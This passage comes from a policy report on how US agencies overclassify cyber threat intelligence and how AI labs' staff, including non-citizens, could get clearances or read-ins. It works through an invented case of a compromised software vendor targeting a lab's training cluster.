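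Classifiers are supposed to consult a guide that explains what to protect and at what level. A guide for an interception program will concentrate on protecting the interception and may offer little help in deciding what a victim could safely be told. Many guides are also poor or unread. Of 75 people interviewed at the Department of Homeland Security, 15 had never used or seen one. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found faults in eight of the nine guides its inspectors examined. Two did not state which level applied to each item of information. The nine came from the Commerce and State Departments and a defense research agency, so they are weak evidence about the NSA's guides.

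Software can make the problem worse. A classified email system at the Department of Energy automatically gave every message the highest marking the system allowed. The Defense Department's inspector general found that users often accepted the default marking without considering whether it was appropriate.

### What the inspectors counted

The 9/11 Commission warned that overclassification interferes with "accurate, actionable, and timely information sharing". According to Courthouse News, Congress cited the commission's findings in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which mostly called for agencies to communicate better with one another. The law also ordered inspectors general to review their agencies twice, by 2013 and by 2016. The Council summarized the work of 13 inspectors general, who examined 3,797 documents and emails in all. Only a few of them counted over-classified documents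 separately from other mistakes.

| Department and round | Sample | Over-classified |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, 2013 | 220 documents | 23 (about 10%), including other misclassified documents |
| State, 2013 | 34 documents | 1 (3%) |
| Agency for International Development, 2013 | 21 documents | 0 |
| Energy, 2016 | 232 documents and emails | Up to 17 (7%), possibly including wrong declassification instructions |
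| Transportation, 2016 | 70 documents | Estimated 7.5% in one component and 3.5% in another |

These rates are much lower than the error rates in the same reviews. The Defense Department's inspector general found some discrepancy in 70% of the documents, and HuffPost (2014) reported 170 marking errors in 56 classified FBI documents. Most such errors are clerical, such as a missing date or an outdated legal reference, but they can still hinder a warning. If a document doesn't show who classified it, an official who wants to challenge the marking may not know whom to ask.

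The samples are small, so chance could have affected the results considerably. If one in ten of the development agency's documents had been over-classified, a random sample of 21 would have contained none of them about 11% of the time.

Deciding what counts as overclassified is also difficult. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general thought parts of a scientific report were overclassified until the security office explained the danger of releasing them. A less patient inspector or a weaker explanation would have led to a different count. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the Defense Department review superficial because it mainly checked whether officials had followed procedure, and noted that overclassification has no generally accepted definition.

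The table includes no agency whose main work is intelligence, which is its biggest gap for AI companies. The CIA, the NSA and four other intelligence bodies had their own reviews. The Council's report covers these on a single page, which criticizes the agencies' training and self-inspections but gives no over-classification rate.

Later figures don't fill the gap. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office found errors in 34% of the 161 documents it reviewed at five agencies. The most common error was a missing list of sources. The office had trouble finding documents to review at some agencies, and one agency's hundreds of "classified documents" turned out to be mostly email replies and forwards. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the office has not published government-wide counts of classification decisions since 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor.

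Senior officials have nevertheless said that the problem is serious. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence (2022), wrote to Senators Ron Wyden and Jerry Moran that flaws in the classification system undermined national security by making it harder to share information in time. She added that the resources devoted to fixing the problem were insufficient. Nextgov's *U.S. Spy Chief Reiterates ‘Overclassification’ Concerns* (2022) reports that she repeated the point to a Senate committee that May. Haines had been deputy director of the CIA, so she knew the system from inside and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. But in the letter she was answering a question about declassification. She did not estimate how much was over-classified, and she listed allies, oversight bodies and the public as those missing out, without mentioning companies under attack.

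### Few figures on cyber threats

No published figure appears to show what share of cyber threat indicators agencies classify too highly, although the 2015 information sharing act required reviews that should have produced better evidence. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, agency leaders had to report within a year whether they had classified indicators correctly, and inspectors general must check classification in their reviews every two years.

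The reviews repeatedly mention classification as an obstacle to sharing. C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019) reported that sharing had improved over two years but that classification levels remained a barrier. When inspectors general surveyed seven financial-sector agencies, some respondents blamed intelligence agencies' classification decisions, according to Nextgov's *Survey* (2020). These findings don't necessarily mean that the intelligence was over-classified, since a correctly classified report is just as hard to share.

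Classification is only one of several obstacles to sharing. Wiley Connect's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, a law firm's account of one of the reviews, reports that some agencies kept indicators within the government or shared them only with the industry they were responsible for, and that others worried about endangering current operations. A lab could therefore miss a warning that was never classified, especially since no single agency is clearly responsible for AI companies.

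Judging by the available evidence, agencies probably classify some threat intelligence unnecessarily, but nobody outside government can say how much. The second complaint matters more for a report like the intercept, and no inspector general seems to have measured it. A study could do so by sampling properly classified threat reports, asking a cleared security engineer to underline the facts a company could use, and asking the originators how many of those facts they could have released.

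### What it costs the defenders

The most obvious harm from an unnecessary classification marking is a delayed warning. Engineers at an AI lab may also spend weeks investigating a supplier that a government analyst already knows is compromised. If ten labs use that supplier, all ten may do the same work separately.

Clearing employees only partly solves this problem. Suppose a lab's head of security reads in a SCIF that a certain domain is dangerous, and a week later a security firm publishes an article identifying the same domain. She can send the article to her engineers, but she can't tell them that a classified report supports it. If they consider the firm unreliable, she has to argue from the article alone. If the article had come out first, she would have learned from the classified report only that the government knew too. That confirmation has some value, but probably less than an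 unclassified phone call on the first day.

The same fact often appears at two classification levels. In the 2013 Defense Department review, 60% of 129 classifiers said they had seen similar information in documents with different classifications. Some of those differences may have been justified because the sources differed. But a reader who sees only the secret version can't easily tell that a public one exists.

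Classifying too much can also weaken the protection of real secrets. In 2022, Mark Bradley, then director of the oversight office, warned of a "tsunami" of classified records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why we're drowning in a 'tsunami' of government secrets* (2022), officials were classifying so much that they could no longer prioritize the truly sensitive material.

### When harmless facts add up

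Several facts that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, so agencies have a good reason to withhold some harmless facts. Suppose 40 foreign officers know the vendor's name, 30 know the domain and 25 know the date, but only four know all three. Each fact alone leaves the foreign service with at least 25 suspects. If the NSA releases all three, even in separate warnings to different companies, the service has four. Section 1.7(e) of the executive order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that deserves protection.

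The editor who removes the secrets may not know what other offices have already released, and nobody in Washington knows everything a foreign intelligence service can add from its own records. Caution is therefore reasonable, especially for cyber operations, where a single disclosed detail can lead a target to repair the flaw an agency has been using. After President Trump said in July 2026 that one of his appointees, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official said Pulte could declassify a lot if he didn't care about "blowing up cyber exploits", harming foreign relationships or getting people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*).

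But an official could use this argument to withhold everything, because any fact might combine with some other fact. It should count for most when few people know a fact and the agency can describe what the combination would reveal, and for little when the fact is already public. The NSA could also keep a record of what it has released about each operation, so that its editors could judge the next release against the previous ones.

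### Reforms that have not reached the labs

The Biden administration began an overhaul of the classification system in June 2022, and that October Haines promised reform and new declassification technology, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Moran Secure Commitment from Biden Administration to Reform Classification System* (2022). Interagency talks continued through 2024 and identified some improvements, but the Information Security Oversight Office reports that they produced no new policies. A bipartisan reform bill introduced in 2024 did not become law either.

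In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute urged Congress to define "damage to the national security" more strictly, fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and reward employees who successfully challenge a classification. Fines might offset the incentive to overclassify, though leaders could respond by discouraging challenges. Rewards look unpromising, because agencies could already pay for accurate classification and didn't. Challenges are also rare. In a 2016 survey of 1,988 Defense Department classifiers, 83% knew that the department encouraged challenges, but only 135 said they had made one, formally or informally.

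Software is the most active area of reform. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a small trial of ACME, an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. His memorandum of 5 October requires the trial within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Defense Department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported the rollout on 24 November. The NSA is part of the department, so ACME might one day cover the NSA's decisions.

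A consistent reference could reduce disagreements between guides and stop some needless markings, but earlier software had mixed results. After the Defense Department improved its training and marking tools, the share of documents with errors fell only from 70% to 63%. At Homeland Security, a new tool left the error rate about the same, and just nine of 102 users interviewed said they had received training on it. AI tools could also repeat the habits of the officials whose decisions they learn from. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help with overclassification but might also misclassify information faster and make it easier for adversaries to combine released facts.

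ACME mainly targets the first complaint. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes work that might help with the second. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security is testing AI models on real records, partly to help decide what foreign governments may see, a task that resembles writing a tearline. The CIA has shown the board tools that speed up its own public releases. However, the board focuses mostly on historical records, and a tool that works well on 25-year-old files may do worse on a live operation, when nobody yet knows which details the adversary would recognize.

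Any such tool must run on an approved network. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or other infrastructure outside the agency's control. The labs' own models might still do some of this work, since the Pentagon has agreements to deploy them on its classified networks.

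Agencies also need a category for information that is too sensitive to publish but doesn't need to be classified. The government created one in 2010, called controlled unclassified information, which people can receive without a security clearance. A warning to an AI lab could fit it well. Agencies were supposed to issue policies for using the category by the end of 2020. At the end of fiscal 2024, about half had done so. The CIA expected to finish in December 2026, and ODNI gave a date of 31 December 2029.

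## Who in a company can be cleared, and what can they do with what they learn?

Some warnings lose too much information when an agency sanitizes them, so the agency can share them only with someone at the lab who is allowed to read the original. Normally the government must first determine that this person is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level (a personnel clearance) and that the company is eligible too (a facility clearance). When time is short, an agency can instead admit someone to a single briefing.

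### The contractor's route

The National Industrial Security Program sets the rules for companies that handle classified information, mostly under government contracts. A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need access to meet a government requirement. A lab that only wants to know who is attacking it has no such requirement. The rule also bars the lab's staff from access until the government has cleared the company.

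The lab must also be an American company without too much foreign ownership or influence, which could be a problem for a lab that has raised money from foreign funds. Its senior manager and two security officials need their own clearances. Robert Knake, who worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council from 2011 to 2015, writes in *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* that many American chief executives are unwilling to go through the background check. A cleared company still needs separate approval to store secret documents.

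The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications for facility clearances a year, returns 67% of them as incomplete and publishes no processing time, according to Ashley Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. It does publish times for personnel clearances. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, contractors' employees waited 227 days for Top Secret clearances and 156 for Secret, excluding the slowest tenth of cases (ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026)). ClearanceJobs reported that both waits were longer by the third quarter.

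| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| **Total** | **243 days** | **197 days** |

The decision takes longer than the investigation, so a Top Secret clearance would take 146 days even if investigators finished instantly. In the invented vendor case, if an agency nominated the lab's head of security on the day of the intercept, she would be cleared 233 days after the attack was due. She would still need admission to the SI channel.

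The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reported faster investigations, averaging 57 days for Top Secret cases by the end of the second quarter, the fastest in more than a decade. That average covers the agency's investigations in general, not only those of contractors' staff, and excludes the other two stages. GAO has also found that the government's timeliness statistics contain errors and omit unmeasured time at the start of the process, but no plausible correction would bring 243 days close to ten.

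Executive Order 13526, as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, requires agencies to establish a need for access before they start the clearance process. A lab therefore can't have twenty engineers cleared early in case a warning arrives one day, unless an agency accepts the prospect of warnings as a need.

The rules give a willing agency some flexibility. It can sponsor a company for a clearance on the basis of an "agreement" as well as a contract, so a partnership under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 might qualify even if the lab sells the government nothing. It can also request a limited facility clearance for one narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance, if it shows a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. A limited clearance covers only the sponsoring agency's information, so a lab sponsored by the NSA could see the NSA's intercept but not a CIA report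 on the same plot.

### A route for critical infrastructure

Three executive orders created another route for companies that run essential services. Order 13549 of 2010 set up a program for sharing classified information beyond the federal government. In 2013, Order 13636 directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to speed up clearances for people who work for the owners of critical infrastructure. For cybersecurity purposes, Order 13691 of 2015 let DHS decide who in the private sector is eligible and run the sharing itself. Under this last program, DHS also takes on most of the duties of a company's security officer, according to eCFR, which spares the company much of the burden of the contractor's route.

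DHS had a clearance program for the private sector by 2011 (DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program*, 2011). An official nominates someone by filling in a form explaining why they need a clearance, and a senior official must approve the nomination. The nominee then completes the same long questionnaire as a government employee (DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*). DHS doesn't appear to publish how many people now hold clearances through the program. The part of DHS that ran it has since become CISA, so the cuts to CISA's staff may have slowed the program.

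AI companies could probably use this route if DHS wanted them to. The law on applications, as given in Counsel Stack's *Clearances*, covers infrastructure owners, members of industry councils and information-sharing organizations, and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". That last phrase could include a lab's head of security. But the law only requires DHS to make the application process available, and the 2015 program is for "critical infrastructure partners", which may or may not include a company whose main product is a model. A lab would have a stronger case if it belonged to the information technology industry's council, or to the AI information-sharing center proposed in 2025, if that center is created.

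The electricity industry's long experience suggests that belonging to a recognized sector helps people get cleared, though not everyone who needs a clearance gets one. The agenda for a June 2025 meeting at the Department of Energy, in ToxicDocs (2025), lists a Secret briefing for electricity executives, then a Top Secret SCI briefing, then an unclassified discussion. Defense Daily's *Energy Grid Personnel Lacking Clearances To Access Classified Cyber Attack Info* reports that after an earlier exercise simulating attacks on the grid, the industry's reliability body found that many utility employees lacked clearances and couldn't analyze or share information about major threats.

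### Cleared for one day

A one-time read-in gives someone temporary access to a specific piece of classified information. Carrier Management (2013) reported that in April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives and security officers one-day clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a classified video conference. Attackers had been flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic for most of a year, and US officials blamed Iran. Richard McFeely, who oversaw the FBI's cyber cases, said the bankers learned "who was behind the keyboards".

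That information did not stop the attacks, which were still disrupting bank websites a month later (Schwartz, 2013, *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign*). A bank filters hostile traffic in much the same way whoever sends it. The FBI and DHS probably achieved more by sharing a list of 130,000 IP addresses that the attackers had used, which can't have been very secret because they sent it to 129 other countries. The list helped some of those countries clean infected computers.

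Election officials had a worse experience. Axios' *Nielsen* (2018) reports that the Homeland Security secretary told senators that only about 20 of 150 state and local election officials had clearances in March 2018. A month earlier, intelligence officials had briefed representatives of all 50 states on foreign threats to their election systems. ODNI told CyberScoop that those without clearances had received a "one-time limited read-in" (*ODNI holds classified briefings on election security for all 50 states*).

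In Route Fifty's *State Officials Want More Election Security Intel From Feds* (2018), Kim Wyman, Washington's secretary of state, said the briefing confirmed what officials already knew and contained little new. Mac Warner of West Virginia thought it had made things worse, because everyone had signed a promise of silence and could no longer talk about the subject. The day after the briefings, New Hampshire's Bill Gardner was still publicly asking DHS how sure it was that Russia had broken into Illinois' voter registration system. The states later did testing and training, but Wyman's office had already been expanding its security tests, so little of that can be credited to the briefing. DHS extended the practice to voting equipment companies, whose representatives received a classified briefing that October (DHS, 2018).

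Russian military hackers knocked out much of Viasat's satellite network at the start of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. US agencies then gave a "significant number" of members of the space industry's information-sharing center temporary access to classified information, including people whose companies had no government contracts, according to Via Satellite (2022). Kevin Coggins, a board member of the center, called this unprecedented, although banks and states had received much the same treatment years earlier. The satellite case is still the most useful precedent for AI labs, because the agencies accepted that a company's place in a threatened industry was enough to create a need to know.

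What the satellite executives did with the information isn't public. Niv David, a security director at Ericsson, objected from the audience at a conference: "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry". His objection applies well to that attack, because the attackers used general-purpose malware that could have hit many organizations that weren't briefed.

The pipeline industry offers the best example of a secret briefing that led to action. After criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) brought the chief executives of more than two dozen pipeline operators to the White House for a top-secret briefing. TSA was planning to order better security and knew that the companies' security chiefs would have to ask these executives for the money (EUCI's *TSA Official* (2023)). The executives learned at the briefing why the threat was serious,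 but their engineers needed no clearance to read the orders. The orders required, among other things, a cybersecurity coordinator who was eligible for a clearance and whom officials could reach at any hour, according to Troutman Pepper (2021).

TSA could order pipeline companies to make changes because it regulates pipelines. No agency has comparable power to order an AI lab to change its supplier controls, but the NSA could tell the lab's executives the classified reasons for changing them and give its engineers unclassified advice.

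### When there is no time to ask the originator

The emergency exception in the classification order lets an agency brief someone who isn't otherwise eligible, and FindLaw's *Emergency authority* sets out the conditions. Recipients must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the government keeps custody of any document except in extraordinary cases. The official who shares the information should tell its originator about the disclosure within 72 hours, or as soon as the emergency allows, and within 30 days at the latest.

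The FBI could therefore brief the lab first and notify the NSA afterwards, which would save the days that an ORCON request takes. The recipient could presumably act on the information, since the rule ties the disclosure to a purpose, in this case stopping the attack. But the FBI would first have to decide that an attack on a training cluster threatens the homeland. If it used the exception over the NSA's objections, the NSA might also send it fewer reports in the future.

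### Four days with the vendor's name

In the invented case, the lab's head of security reads the full intercept on day six but can't share any of it with the uncleared engineer who runs the cluster. She can't name the vendor in a ticket, the written request that tells engineers what to change, because dozens of uncleared people can read the ticket system. She can't even search the lab's network records for the domain, because that would mean typing a classified detail into an ordinary computer. If she did any of this, she could face some of the criminal, civil and administrative penalties described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022).

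She still needs the NSA's permission to act on the report. On a strict reading, this applies even to disguised actions, such as reviewing every supplier because of the intercept but telling her staff that the insurers asked for it.

| What she might do | What she needs first |
|---|---|
| Continue a supplier audit in the order already planned | Nothing |
| Tell the FBI, in the SCIF, how and when the cluster installs updates | Nothing |
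| Review all tools that update themselves, with another plausible reason | Permission to act |
| Pause every outside update for two weeks | Permission to act |
| Block this vendor and no other | Permission to act, and in practice a tearline, because engineers will ask why |
| Search the network records for the domain | Approval to use the domain on an unclassified system |
| Tell the engineer which vendor to distrust | An approved tearline, or a read-in for him |

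A review with another plausible reason is the most promising of these, if she chooses its scope well. Suppose the lab has 300 suppliers and her team can check 15 a day. If the team checked them in random order, it would have a 20% chance of reaching the right one within four days. If she limits the review to the 30 tools that update themselves on the training cluster, the team can finish in two days. A recent public attack on another software supplier would be a believable reason for choosing that group.

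The check might find nothing, because the tampered update hasn't arrived yet. To keep the lab safe, she also has to pause updates for all 30 tools during the review. The foreign service would see the lab's machines stop fetching updates from its server, but if it asked around, it would hear about a general review that also affected 29 other products.

Disguising the review as a routine audit has drawbacks. Engineers will treat it as routine and may leave the last few tools until Monday. Some may argue for an exception because they need the monitoring tool, and she can't tell them why this one matters more than the others. When the review ends with a clean result, they will expect to switch the updates back on. The disguise can protect the lab for a week or two while the NSA prepares a tearline, but the lab will still need the tearline.

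The FBI could avoid part of the problem by reading in the engineer as well as his boss. The bank briefings show that it can do this at a local field office, although an SCI report would need a suitable room. But many software teams require a second engineer to approve any change to shared machines, so the FBI might have to read in both engineers, or one would have to mislead the other. Clearing a whole security team in advance would help more but take much more work.

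She may contribute most by telling the government about the lab's plans. The NSA doesn't know when the lab will next shut down the cluster for maintenance, or that the lab was already thinking of replacing the vendor. If maintenance is due on day eight, she can propose stopping the updates then and leaving them off, which would look much less suspicious than stopping them abruptly on day six. That lowers the risk to the source and might persuade the NSA to allow an action it would otherwise refuse. An uncleared employee couldn't have this conversation, because she wouldn't know which part of the lab's schedule mattered.

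### Trust, or an expensive promise of silence

Supporters of clearances say that companies need context as well as technical details. Knake (2019) argued in *Preparing for the Future*, testimony to Congress, that companies under threat from foreign states must understand who is targeting them, why, and what the attackers may do next. This context is hard to convey in a sanitized text. A lab that knows a state wants to sabotage its training runs will make different choices from one that expects theft, but the evidence of the state's intent may be too sensitive for a tearline.

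Cleared people can also talk to one another. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon's classified network for defense contractors proved valuable more for collaboration among the participants than for the government secrets that were supposed to make it useful. Such collaboration might matter even more for AI labs, which are wary of sharing information about attacks with competitors.

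But Knake, who wants more people cleared, told the same hearing that classified briefings raise awareness, though they are "not useful for operational purposes". He would solve this with a classified network where companies could receive secret details and coordinate in real time. Jim Robb, who ran the electricity industry's reliability body, mainly wanted faster declassification. He told a House subcommittee "We don't need to know the origins", according to Daily Energy Insider's *Energy grid experts see need for more information sharing with government*. Robb is right about an engineer who has to block a server, because the engineer needs only the server's name and a reason to believe the warning.

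A briefing can even leave its recipient less free to speak or act than before. Until day six, the head of security could tell anyone that she distrusted the vendor and wanted to drop it. Once she has read the intercept, the same remark might confirm a secret, so a cautious lawyer would advise her to say nothing. If she had already planned to replace the vendor, she might now delay in case the change looked like a leak. Warner made a similar complaint about the election briefings.

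Whether a clearance helps therefore depends largely on the holder's job. An executive who controls the budget can respond to a secret briefing by spending more on security, as TSA hoped the pipeline executives would, without revealing what the briefing said. A head of security can also act without revealing it if she has the authority to pause all updates and the originator has agreed to the pause. A cleared employee with no control over the budget or the cluster, such as someone who only works on military projects, can do very little.

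In the vendor case, an unclassified call on day three that names the vendor would be more useful than the full intercept on day six. If the NSA won't release the name, a briefing is much better than silence if it comes with permission to pause updates, and barely useful otherwise. Before signing the nondisclosure agreement, the head of security can ask whether she will be free to act, and the FBI can answer without revealing what the report contains. She will probably sign whatever the answer is, because refusing would mean learning nothing, so the FBI should get the NSA's permission for the pause before inviting her.

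## What changes when many of a lab's staff are not US citizens?

Some of a lab's engineers can't get a clearance however long they wait, because the US government gives clearances only to US citizens and the labs recruit from all over the world. Suppose the engineer who runs the training cluster in the invented case is a Canadian with a green card. The head of security can still ask the NSA for permission to pause updates, but she has almost no chance of getting permission to show him the intelligence.

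### The exception for rare skills

Non-citizens who need classified information can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), distinguishes this authorization from a clearance. It covers one program or project and ends when that work ends. If the person sees classified information outside its scope, the government treats that information as compromised.

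The exception goes back to *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995). Section 2.6 allows an agency to give a foreign employee with special expertise access to classified information if it has "compelling reasons" related to its mission. The order counts contractors' staff as employees, but if the lab has no government contract, an agency head would have to decide that the engineer acts on the agency's behalf. That would be hard to justify for someone protecting their own company's machines.

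A Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways is stricter. The person must have a unique or unusual skill that the department urgently needs, and there must be no available US citizen who has that skill and either has or could get a clearance. An engineer who built the cluster's update system might pass this test but still couldn't read the intercept.

| Limit on the authorization | Effect in the vendor case |
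|---|---|
| Nothing above Secret | The intercept is Top Secret |
| One specific program or project | An agency would have to set one up around the warning |
| No interim access while the application is pending | The attack is due within ten days |
| A written disclosure decision or an export license must come first | One more official has to agree |
| Another government's intelligence needs that government's written consent | This applies if an ally overheard the officers |

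DCSA also requires a Top Secret-level background investigation, even though the access goes no higher than Secret. The investigation alone took 97 days in the recent figures for contractors' staff. Even if the NSA wrote a Secret version of the report, a NOFORN marking would prevent the engineer from reading it until the NSA agreed to remove the marking.

DCSA says citizens of NATO countries may also see NATO's own classified information while working on a specific NATO contract, if their government certifies their clearance. That access would not extend to an NSA report about an American lab.

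Naturalized and dual US citizens can hold a clearance and read NOFORN material. But investigators will probably look harder at their foreign ties, and the 1995 order requires everyone with access to classified information to let investigators see records of their foreign travel. A citizen with close family in China may therefore be eligible but still wait a long time for a decision, or be refused.

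### Foreign owners and managers

A company's own eligibility for a clearance also depends on nationality. Its senior manager must be cleared, so a lab run by a non-citizen would have to give that position to a citizen before the government could clear the company.

A lab with a powerful foreign investor may need a special security agreement, which restricts the investor's influence over classified work. For the most sensitive categories of information, the government may also have to find that giving the company access serves the national interest. When the Information Security Oversight Office explained an earlier change to its rules, it said this finding should usually take no longer than the decision on the company's eligibility. SCI is an exception because the agency that controls it must also agree.

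The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) dropped the national interest requirement for certain companies under these agreements. Because the intercept is SCI, a lab outside that group would have to wait for one more agency before anyone there could read it. A lab with foreign money should find out which rules apply to it well before a warning arrives.

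### How many people are affected?

No frontier lab appears to publish how many of its staff are not US citizens. The best public estimate comes from Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team. At an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026, she estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not citizens and that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

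The second estimate describes researchers worldwide, so it doesn't show that half of any lab's staff are foreign. It also covers only researchers, while the people who would act on a warning are mostly security and infrastructure engineers. Mulligan was arguing for a faster route to citizenship for foreign AI workers, which gave her a reason to stress how many there are, but also a reason to find out the actual number.

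Figures for foreign-born staff would overstate the problem, because many immigrants have become citizens. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), an article in the Post, reports that five of the six technology leaders who received national medals from President Trump in October were immigrants, including Sergey Brin and Elon Musk. Both are US citizens, so their birthplaces alone would not stop them from getting clearances. Counts based on where researchers went to university are even less useful, since they measure neither birthplace nor citizenship.

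Even a modest share of non-citizens can matter when several people have to work on the same problem. If a third of a lab's engineers are not citizens and the lab picks two at random to work on a fix, the chance that both are citizens is 44%. For five engineers it is 13%. A lab would not pick at random, and it could often find a citizen to approve a change or search the network records, but it has less choice when only one person understands how the cluster installs updates.

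### Two groups in one team

Suppose the FBI gives the two US citizens on a six-person cluster team a classified briefing on why a vendor is dangerous. They can't explain the danger to the other four, including the Canadian who normally handles updates. If he asks why they have taken over his job for a week, they have to give him a false reason or none. He may also unknowingly undo their work, for example by restoring a connection he thinks someone cut by mistake.

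If the head of security invites only the Americans to a closed meeting, everyone else on the team, including any insider, can guess that a classified warning has arrived. She would do better to use an existing small incident group that she chose for other reasons, even if one or two of its members have to miss part of the discussion.

An unclassified tearline avoids all of this because anyone at the lab can read it. The originator's extra effort in writing one is therefore more valuable at an AI lab than at a defense contractor, where jobs with access to secrets already go to citizens. A Secret tearline would be a much smaller improvement, since it would help cleared Americans who lack SCI access but not the Canadian.

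In June 2026, the US government used an export control directive, rather than the classification system, to divide a lab's staff by nationality. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. The order followed a dispute over a perceived security flaw in the models and applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because complying person by person would have been difficult.

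The directive was about who could use the models, not about warnings. But labs increasingly defend themselves with their own models, so an engineer who loses access to a model may also lose a tool for investigating an attack. A similar order during the vendor case could leave the Canadian unable to read the warning or use the lab's best model to search for the tampered update.

### When the report is about a colleague

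A report about a recruited insider is especially hard to sanitize at a lab with an international staff. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service has recruited one of its own nationals at the lab. An editor might remove the name but keep the country, which seems general enough to release. If 60 employees come from that country, each has about a 1.7% chance of being the recruit. Suspending all 60 would punish 59 innocent people and alert the foreign service.

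A warning about what the recruit can access would be more useful to the lab. If the report shows that the service expects to get a particular model's weights, the lab can require two people to approve every copy of those weights. That would protect the weights without accusing anyone, and it would still work if the NSA was wrong about the recruit's nationality.

Green card holders generally count as US persons under US intelligence law, but as foreign nationals under NOFORN. An agency therefore has to follow special rules before it gives a green card holder's name to an employer, yet the employee would not be allowed to read a NOFORN report about himself, even if it cleared him of suspicion.

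A recent case at OpenAI has raised public suspicions of this kind, but no one has established that a state was behind it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room, plugged into a television. OpenAI used its own models to trace the device, reported it to the FBI and fired an engineer, a Saudi national. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

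The only charge in the complaint is using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) says that video from 5 October shows the engineer planting the device. OpenAI found a device in September, so the video can't show him planting that one. Tucker says the video, taken by a camera the company added after that discovery, shows him checking behind the television.

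Prosecutors have pointed to the former OpenAI engineer's links with Saudi Arabia mainly to argue that he might flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that they cited frequent contact with a member of the royal family, and that Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail on 19 October. Prosecutors also alleged that the Saudi government had booked one-way flights for him and his family, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

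The next day, prosecutors moved to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a judge would hear the motion on 3 December. Focal News says the motion describes dozens of recordings of meetings, many of which may contain trade secrets. No trial has tested these allegations, and contact with a government doesn't prove that someone works for it.

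Nothing public suggests that an intelligence agency warned OpenAI. The company found the recorder and told the FBI. Afterwards, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that companies needed to be wary of state-sponsored espionage, and an unnamed former CIA official called the case "probably the tip of the iceberg", according to Slashdot. A lab's security team could not act on the former official's remark, even if it was right.

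### What the law allows a lab to do

A lab can't simply decide to hire only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four workers from rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green card holders because of their citizenship status. Green card holders who put off applying for citizenship can lose this protection, and workers on temporary visas don't have it. The Civil Rights Act separately forbids larger employers to discriminate by national origin, and that protects visa holders too.

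The immigration law makes an exception where another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship, or where the Attorney General finds that a citizenship requirement is essential for a company to do business with an agency. A lab could therefore reserve a job for a citizen if a classified contract required it, but it would have a weaker case if it only hoped to receive classified warnings. An agreement under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 might strengthen that case, but the memorandum doesn't require partner companies to employ citizens.

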